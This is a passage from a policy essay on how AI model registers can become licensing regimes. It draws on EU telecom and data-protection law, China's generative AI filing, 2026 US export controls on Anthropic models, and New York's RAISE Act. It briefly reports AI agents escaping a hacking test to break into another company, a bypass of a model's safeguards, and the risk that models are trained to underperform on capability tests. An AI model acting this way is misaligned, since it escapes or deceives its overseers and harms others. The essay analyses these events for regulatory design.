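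Permission systems can also become filing systems. In the 1990s, European Union countries could require a telecommunications company to obtain an individual license before it offered telephone service or built a network, and the conditions varied by country. The EU's Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced most of these licenses with a "general authorisation", a set of rules that applied to every provider. A country could still require a company to notify the regulator, but the company could begin as soon as it had done so. In the notice, the regulator could require only basic facts such as the company's identity, a contact person, a short description of the service and the planned starting date.

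Regulators could still fine a company that broke the rules, and could stop one that did so seriously and repeatedly. EU countries also kept individual permissions for radio frequencies and telephone numbers, because two companies often can't use the same one. Scarcity was also the reason for licensing American radio stations in 1927.

Data protection is a harder case for supporters of registration, because the EU abandoned a filing duty it thought wasn't working. A 1995 directive required organizations, with some exceptions, to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer, and the authorities kept public registers of these notifications. In 2012 the European Commission estimated that abolishing general notification would save businesses about €130 million a year. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, dropped the requirement. Its preamble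 says that notification had imposed costs but had not always improved data protection.

Under EU data protection law, organizations now keep their own records of how they process personal data and show them to officials on request. An organization that plans to process data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first assess the danger. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the authority before starting. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give advice, and it can prohibit the processing. The EU replaced a light filing duty on almost all organizations with something close to a notify-and-wait rule for a few.

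The old data protection duty applied to ordinary employers and shops, whose notices gave officials little reason to act. This is a good argument against an AI register that covers every company using AI, but a much weaker one against a register of frontier developers, because an office with a dozen filers can read every entry. The same argument would apply to the smaller register if its entries never affected a decision.

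### Why the rules changed

The most familiar explanation is a visible disaster. It fits medicines best, though it explains the timing of the 1962 drug amendments better than their contents. The FDA's own history traces the amendments largely to hearings held by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. Thalidomide gave Congress a reason to act, and it then required that drugs be effective. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did help people sleep.

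Legislators in a hurry tend to use existing drafts. After a serious AI accident, Congress could turn to the MONITOR Act, which contains an approval requirement, even if approval would not have prevented the accident. People who prefer registration would be wise to prepare their own response in advance, such as a power to suspend a model.

Pesticide regulation changed without a comparable disaster. The problem was that officials had recorded objections to products they judged unsafe, then registered the products anyway. A few cases were enough to prompt change, since Ribicoff himself thought these protest registrations were rare. A register makes such embarrassment more likely because it creates a record of what officials knew. New York's AI office could face the same problem if a developer's quarterly summary described an alarming internal model, since section 1428 gives the office no stated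 power to stop the developer.

Some supporters of a pure register may see this as an advantage because it would pressure legislators to act. Others may conclude that the pesticide register would have lasted longer with a narrow power to object. The second view seems more persuasive to me than it would to a legislator who wants licensing anyway.

 

A shortage of reviewers causes problems whether filings take effect by default or require a decision. Kelsey's colleagues worried about accidentally letting a drug through on the 60th day, and EPA built up a backlog once it had to decide on every chemical. The EU reduced the work by limiting the filings officials had to handle to those most likely to matter.

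Companies sometimes prefer a permission system to a filing duty. Broadcasters wanted protection from interference, and device makers wanted a letter confirming that they were selling lawfully. The American Chemistry Council supported the 2016 amendment whose delays it now criticizes. The industry wanted the public to trust federal oversight and federal decisions to override some of the state rules that had multiplied. Large AI developers face a similar patchwork of state laws, so they may accept a federal license in exchange for a single set of rules, particularly if licensing also makes it harder for newer rivals to compete.

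### How often this happens

These histories can't be used to estimate how likely an AI register is to become a license. This section includes the five American cases because they became licenses. The share of filing duties that became licenses would be 50% if there were ten comparable duties in all, but only 2.5% if there were 200. To find the actual share, a researcher would have to list every filing duty Congress created over some period and follow each to the present. No one seems to have done this.

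Other filing duties have not become permission systems. The law on foreign agents, passed in 1938, the same year as the drug law, still requires only registration. Since 1994, companies have generally had to notify the FDA 75 days before selling a dietary supplement with a new ingredient, and they may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond. The FDA's rules for food packaging became less strict. Until 1997, a manufacturer generally couldn't use a new substance in packaging until the agency approved it by regulation, but now it can usually file a notice that takes effect after 120 days unless the FDA objects.

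The explanations have the same problem, because looking only at rules that changed makes every disaster seem to lead to a license. Ephedra, a stimulant sold in diet supplements, caused a national scandal after doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and deaths, including that of a professional baseball player in 2003. The FDA banned it the following year, but Congress did not make supplement companies obtain approval before selling their products.

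The original filing duties in the table lasted between 14 and 40 years, with a median of 17, before becoming licenses. These figures exclude duties that are still in force, which have no end date, so the typical filing duty probably lasts longer.

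## When an AI filing works as a license: China and the United States

Officials can turn a filing duty into a license without the legislature amending the law. Chinese regulators did this for generative AI in 2023, under rules that formally require little more than a filing. In June 2026 the US government delayed an OpenAI model by asking the company to wait, weeks after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing.

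To spot such cases, an observer has to ask the two classifying questions about practice as well as the written rules. Has any developer launched a model without hearing from officials, and if so, what happened? Has a launch ever been delayed because officials disliked what the model did?

### China's rules on paper

China's first AI filing duty took effect in March 2022. It covered algorithms that recommend posts and videos online, if they could influence public opinion or mobilize people. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, notes that a company had ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details. This looks like plain registration, because a filing made after launch can't delay it.

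The April 2023 draft of the rules for generative AI would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. After companies including Baidu and SenseTime objected, the final version that July required the assessment only for services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. Article 17 refers providers to the 2022 procedure for the filing itself, so anyone reading only the text would expect the filing to be another notice due after launch.

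Companies behaved as if they needed permission. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until August 31, after officials cleared it.

### From self-assessment to a published number

A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing. This is largely a formality, but it can take up to 40 working days, according to *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* by AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market. Many products need nothing more. If a product lets the public use a generative model, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, expects a second and much more demanding filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls this "dual filing".

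For the second filing, the company must assess its own model and submit the report. The assessment follows a technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which ETO AGORA reproduces in English. The standard names more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere, but others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that also translated the standard.

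The company also submits its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, according to the filing guide from Tech Jack Solutions. Two further sets contain at least 500 prompts each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. To meet the standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

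Next, the company creates test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The file also goes to the national office in Beijing. Several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process gave Bit Wise differing accounts of whether provinces run tests themselves or only forward documents, and the practice may vary by province.

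Once officials are satisfied, the provincial office publishes the filing, and the national office adds it to a list that it updates periodically. The company must then display its filing number prominently in the product or on its details page, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

Services built on a model that has already completed the filing have a lighter duty, called registration. For example, a travel company that adds a chatbot by sending its customers' questions to Baidu's filed model needs only to register with the local office. But if the company fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own servers, it needs the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. Registration saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times, though a poorly designed product can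 still misuse a model that passed its tests.

### Counts, waiting times and refusals

| Total completed by | Generative AI filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The 2026 figures come from AppInChina. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are the 2025 totals minus the additions MLex reports for that year. Officials cleared 240 services in the first half of 2026, or about nine a week, so they evidently aren't using the filing to keep the market small. However, the totals don't show how long each company waited.

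There seems to be no official figure for the wait. Bit Wise suggests that some companies could spend a long time repeatedly testing and adjusting, and that some may launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling to keep up in 2024 and was considering putting only riskier models through the heavier process. That August, the head of the CAC promised to streamline the filing and reduce its cost to companies.

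The government doesn't publish refusals either. Another lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The Chinese news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. This isn't a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56% of the other 245 had completed the filing. The models that hadn't could have been waiting, unsuccessful or never submitted.

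### Is the Chinese filing a license?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about how closely registration resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a license. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

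Zhang's description fits the text of the rules, but Sheehan's fits the procedure the lawyers described to Bit Wise. A public-facing service has to wait if officials don't respond, and officials can hold it back because of its answers. The generative AI filing is therefore a license by the two classifying questions. But most of the evidence for this is from the first half of 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

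This license covers much less than a frontier AI license would. A Chinese company can apparently train a very large model and use it internally without the heavier filing, because the duty to file depends on offering a service to the public. The tests also focus on the content of the model's answers, so they may do little to stop a model that is good at hacking but gives cautious answers about politics.

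In August 2023, a group of scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that explicitly separates filing from permission. Only products and services on a "negative list" would need a permit, and everything else would need only a filing. The draft has no legal force. If it were enacted, companies would at least know in advance which procedure applied to them, although a government could keep adding to the list until most models needed a permit.

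### The American order of June 2026

In the United States, voluntary review became something like permission in less than a month. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't want to threaten the country's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the proposed government review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

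Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would receive the model early.

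Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, count the 30 days back from public release. The executive order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places them before release to the trusted partners. If those partners then had the model for three weeks, the public would get it up to 51 days after the government did.

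Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for AI models. Two standard clauses at the end of the order limit how much this protects developers. One preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so an official who can't cite section 3 as authority for a license can still use a different law. The other provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue the government for violating section 3(c).

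### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records.

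The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company that it needs an export license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

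Both were unusual grounds for restricting a chatbot. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's parameters, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive them. According to Mayer Brown, three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

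The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the test results.

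On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls entirely. Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it restored access on July 1, 19 days after access was withdrawn. Until June 30 Anthropic legally needed a license to export the models, though not to release them. Because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, the export requirement had the same effect as a license requirement for release.

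### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. Instead, it offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that officials had requested this and that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

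No order required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up, received the same request. At $500,000 in profit a day, a 12-day delay would cost it $6 million. If it refused and the government forced it to withdraw the model for 19 days, it would lose $9.5 million in profit and perhaps another $50 million from customers who left for good. Larkfield would save money by waiting if it thought the chance of a forced withdrawal was more than about one in ten.

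### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and went over it with more than a dozen companies at the White House on August 4. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only companies in the process would see the details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the framework exempts open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is hard to defend if the aim is to stop dangerous releases, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

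Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the accompanying index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, confidential business information and legal advice among its reasons for withholding records.

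Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were still involved in choosing who could use unreleased models almost seven weeks after they finished the framework. The messages don't prove that officials also decided when the public could have the models.

### Is the American framework a license?

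Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest argument that the United States has a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and every developer knows that Commerce can repeat what it did to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

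Conner also worries that secret rules could allow favoritism. A president could make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or delay one company's model while approving a rival's. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

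The first argument for the contrary view is that the order imposes no duty on anyone. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point. In July, the Congressional Research Service described the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, which suggests that participation is voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes the order for building much of what a good regime would need without making it mandatory.

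The government can also argue that it treated Anthropic as an exception. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had released Fable without needing anyone's approval. Commerce acted only after learning of the problem, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. This resembles an emergency suspension more than a license. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

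The order is voluntary on paper, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI waited. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk (Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). For GPT-5.6, at least, the government's request worked as a license. It is harder to tell whether the framework has worked that way since August. The best test would be a developer that declined to take part and released a covered model anyway, but there seems to be no public case of this.

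### India's two-week permission rule

India's government openly told platforms to seek permission for some AI models, then changed its mind. On March 1, 2024, a week after Google's Gemini chatbot angered a minister with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the information technology ministry sent online platforms an advisory. It told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory didn't define an unreliable model, explain how to apply or set a deadline for the government's answer.

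Start-ups and investors objected at once. On March 4 the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and didn't apply to start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

If enforced, the Indian rule would have been an explicit licensing requirement, though it was doubtful that an advisory could create one. It lasted two weeks, partly because people could read it and object to its requirements, whereas American companies that were not at the August meeting had no text to object to.

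### Signs that a filing has become a permission

The clearest sign that a filing works as a license is that developers don't launch until they receive an answer. This can be checked by comparing the dates when each developer filed, officials replied and the model went on sale. If every launch follows a reply, the filing probably works as a permission. But the company may have chosen to wait, as is usually the case in American share offerings, so it helps to know whether it had planned an earlier launch. Altman's statement about GPT-5.6 is unusually good evidence because companies seldom admit that officials delayed a product.

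A pass mark is another sign that a filing works as a license, because an office that only records filings doesn't need to judge whether a model is good enough. When the criteria are unpublished, a developer can't tell whether officials have a safety concern or a political one. China publishes much of its standard, so a company can run the same kinds of tests before it files. The American threshold is classified. There may be good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret, but they don't justify keeping secret who makes the decision, how long it can take or what grounds officials may give for a delay.

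Penalties may come under laws unrelated to filing, so an observer should also check whether a developer that declines a request faces other consequences, such as an export letter or a lost government contract. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred some of these indirect penalties. A single such event may have an innocent explanation, so an observer should compare how the government treats other companies whose models have similar abilities. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put comparable models under the same controls, which makes the action against Anthropic look less like an even-handed safety rule.

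Finally, a developer may have no decision to appeal. A Chinese company that never receives a number has only been asked to improve its model, and OpenAI had received only a request. Anthropic had a formal order to challenge, but American export law exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, filed the first known lawsuit over the June 12 letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

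## Writing the path from registration to licensing in advance

A legislature that creates a register can specify in the same statute when, if ever, developers will need approval. If it doesn't, officials may decide for it, as they did in China and the United States, or a later legislature may decide in the weeks after an accident.

### The "foot in the door" dispute

In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" wherever policymakers see a need for fuller licensing, for example of models that help manage the power grid. They also thought disclosure and audits might be enough. A year later, *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, denied that a registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but described it as "primarily intended to support future regulation, rather than as a stand-alone regulation itself".

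These positions are consistent if "excessive" regulation means regulation that the evidence doesn't support. But neither paper specifies how much evidence would justify a license or who would judge it, so developers would have to trust future officials.

The critics' case doesn't depend on bad faith. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how a first measure can make a second more likely by making it easier to carry out. One of his examples is gun registration, which would help officials confiscate guns because they would know who owned them. An AI register would likewise give a future licensing office its list of companies, its contacts and some of its staff.

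Another criticism is that the executive, rather than the legislature, may take the next step. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that an earlier version of the law gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. Legislators, and the voters they represent, would have little say as safety standards changed.

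Both criticisms seem right about how a register could grow, but making licensing easier to add later is a drawback only if licensing is a mistake. Fear of licensing, however, does harm from the start. *AI Model Registries* lists "avoiding further regulation" among developers' reasons not to report. The same fear could discourage companies from testing their models, so someone else should run any test that could trigger a license requirement.

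### A staged proposal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the clearest accounts of how filing requirements could become approval requirements. Its domestic plan starts with four duties much like those in Biden's executive order and makes each one stricter in stages.

| Subject | First duty | Next stage | Possible last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
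| Training runs | Notice before the run | A risk assessment before the run | The regulator's approval |
| Security | A description of protections | Stricter, written standards | Help from intelligence agencies against foreign states |
| Data centers | Reports of large sites and large foreign jobs | Anonymized usage reports to auditors | Inspections |
| Release | The company's own test results | Tests by independent bodies | The regulator's approval |

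For training runs, the risk assessment could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, which operators of nuclear power plants already prepare for their plants. The developer would set out the capabilities and risks it expected, its security measures and its testing plans, and independent assessors could comment. At the last stage, the run could go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. Belfield expects this to add little work for companies, since they already assess risks when they plan an expensive run.

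The usage reports are meant to expose undeclared runs. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. To make companies cooperate, governments could allow only those that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

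The plan's weakness is its timing. Each duty becomes stricter "over time", as models grow more capable and risks rise, but Belfield doesn't propose a measurement that would trigger the next stage or a way to return to an earlier one. Belfield also expects existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes", and considers this an advantage, but it is close to what critics of registration fear.

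The first stage has also proved fragile. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, and by the time he posted it in July 2025, Trump had revoked the American reporting duty.

### New York's second act before its first

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the law that takes effect in January 2027. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act, which she signed on March 27, 2026, drops the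 ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

Seven weeks later Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original, introduced two bills to strengthen it. One would let the state office set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Under the New York State Senate's text, it would take effect 30 days after becoming law, or 30 days after the RAISE Act took effect if that act was not yet in force by then. The other, Senate Bill 10373, concerns third-party verification of compliance.

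At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much larger bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. StateScoop reports that the spending threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies that haven't yet released a product. The bill would probably cover Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up, whose $300 million in revenue is too low for the current register. If half of Larkfield's $800 million a year in research spending went to frontier models, that spending would pass $1 billion after two and a half years.

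Covered companies would report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up developing new ones. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that the reports would cover computing resources. Companies would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in research automation, and would need a risk assessment every 90 days.

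The bill would also create "frontier examiners", independent experts who check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The state would license the examiners, not the developers. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

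Two powers go well beyond filing. DIGIT, the office that runs the register, could limit the computing a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity, including a model's release in New York. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a first violation lasting 30 days could cost Larkfield $30 million, a tenth of its yearly revenue.

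As reported, the bill isn't a licensing law, because a developer could go ahead if officials did nothing. But if DIGIT used the bill's computing limits to cap training runs at 5 × 10^26 operations until further notice, a company that wanted a larger run would have to persuade the office to lift the cap, which is much the same as applying for a license. The company could argue in court that New York has no authority over chips in Texas.

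Critics of registration can fairly cite this bill. StateScoop describes the original act as a first step, and the same senator proposed the next step before any company had to comply with the first. But the register can't have prompted the bill, because the registration portal opened on November 10, after Gounardes and Wright had introduced it. Snyder attributes the pressure for a new law to incidents at AI companies, public concern and the lack of a federal policy. New York's law has already become weaker once, so it will not inevitably become stricter.

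The July 2026 break-in is a good enough reason to want examiners and better reports now, but legislators have much less evidence on how to set a computing limit, and the first annual report from DIGIT isn't due until January 2028. They could enact the reporting duties first and delay the power to limit computing until a stated condition is met. The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November and will lapse with the legislative session at the end of the year, so its sponsors could make that change when they reintroduce it.

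A 2025 bill in the New York State Assembly would instead require both registration and licensing of "high-risk advanced artificial intelligence systems" from the outset, and prohibit some systems altogether. Developers would at least know the requirements in advance, but the legislature would have to design the license without any information from the register.

### Five ways to control the next step

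A statute can give an agency a power that takes effect only once an AI system has a stated capability. A federal bill from July 2026 takes a loose version of this approach and would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Unless the law defines the test for that capability, the official who decides has as much discretion as one with no trigger. But a precise test may become outdated as models improve, companies may train their models to do badly on it, and it may miss dangers it wasn't designed to measure. American courts have long accepted laws that take effect when an official finds a certain fact. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a tariff that the president had to impose if he found another country's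 duties unreasonable.

Legislators may prefer a required review, in which officials publish evidence and recommend whether to go further. New York's annual report will be such a review. But reviews are slow, and legislators can ignore them. The office also has an interest in recommending more powers for itself, and if most of the evidence is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the recommendation is sound. An auditor from outside the office could write the review, and the statute could require the legislature to hold a hearing on it within 60 days.

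A date is a simpler trigger than a test. California's legislators deleted a clause from their 2025 bill that would have started independent audits in 2030, a date that now looks late. A date can also end a power. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on how to renew them. Expiry dates can therefore fail in two ways, because legislators may renew a power out of habit or let it lapse for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness.

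The choice of which provisions expire also matters. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, for three years, barred states from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI development. The states would have regained their powers after that unless Congress acted again, so opponents of state regulation would have had a reason to return to the subject before then.

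A new vote for each step best answers Reason Foundation's objection, but a legislature may be too slow. The Center for American Progress considers the danger from automated AI research too urgent for delay, and its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* therefore proposes a special committee of both chambers. A statute could also require a yes-or-no vote within 30 days of an official finding, much as Congress has required prompt votes on trade agreements, but either chamber can change its own rules to avoid the vote. Congress can't save time by letting one chamber cancel an agency's decision, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

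Legislators most often forget to include a route back to lighter duties. Officials seldom volunteer to give up a power, and companies have difficulty proving that a danger has gone. The statute can put the burden of proof on the agency by ending the approval duty unless the agency shows every year that the original condition still holds. The agency could defeat this by repeatedly choosing tests it knew models would fail, so the test should change only if the legislature or an independent panel agrees.

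These mechanisms are of little use if the executive can impose the next step by other means. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force did so in early December 2026, when none of the three main frontier AI bills had become law, by giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### A sample clause

The clause below combines a capability trigger with an expiry date, a fresh vote and a route back to registration. It covers only one danger, help with biological weapons. The test is a trial in which people with no training in biology attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a dangerous virus. Half use the model and half use an ordinary internet search.

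1. Every six months, the office shall choose and pay two evaluators to run the trial, each with 200 people, on the registered model that scores highest on a short biology test. The model shall have the same safeguards as it has for customers.
2. The condition is met if both evaluators find that the share of people who complete the tasks is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model than with a search.
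3. Starting 30 days after the office publishes that finding, no developer may release a model trained with as much compute as the tested model, or more, without the office's approval. The office shall decide within 60 days, and shall approve any model that scores below 20 points in the same trial.
4. This duty ends after 12 months unless the legislature votes to renew it, or earlier if two six-monthly trials in a row find an advantage below 20 points.
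5. No official may use this act or any other law to require approval before release because of a model's dangerous capabilities, except as this clause provides.

Suppose that in early 2028 the evaluators test Larkfield's model, and that 10% of people would complete the tasks using search and 34% would using the model. The model's true advantage is then 24 points, which is above the 20-point line. But because each evaluator has only 100 people in each group, each has about a 76% chance of measuring 20 points or more, and the chance that both do is only about 58%. If the clause instead pooled the results of all 400 people, this model would trigger it about 84% of the time, while a model with a true advantage of 10 points would trigger it only about once in 400 trials.

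The scenario also shows two gaps in item 3. Larkfield's model stays on sale while its rivals' new models need approval, so the office needs a separate power to suspend the model that failed. Item 3 also doesn't cover Larkfield's small distilled model, which may have learned much of the same biology, because it took far less compute to train. Item 3 should also cover any model trained on the tested model's output and any model that scores as high on the short biology test.

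Suppose the law includes those repairs and the office publishes its finding on April 3, 2028. The approval duty begins on May 3. If a rival applies on May 10, the office must answer by July 9, and it must approve the rival's model if the model shows an advantage of only 8 points. Developers then improve their safeguards, and the next two trials find advantages of 12 and 9 points. The duty ends in the spring of 2029 without a vote, and developers go back to filing.

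In the second scenario, AI agents escape from a hacking test and break into another company, as happened in July 2026. The clause does nothing because nobody has tested biology, and item 5 stops officials from improvising a license. Some legislators would see that as a serious failure, although approval before release wouldn't have prevented the original break-in, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

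A second condition would suit this danger better. If a developer's model got into another organization's computers without permission, then for the next 12 months the developer would need approval before running hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Officials would examine how well the test was cut off from the internet, which is easier to judge than how a model will behave. Other developers would continue to file as before. The developer might be slow to admit the break-in, so the office should also accept a report from the victim.
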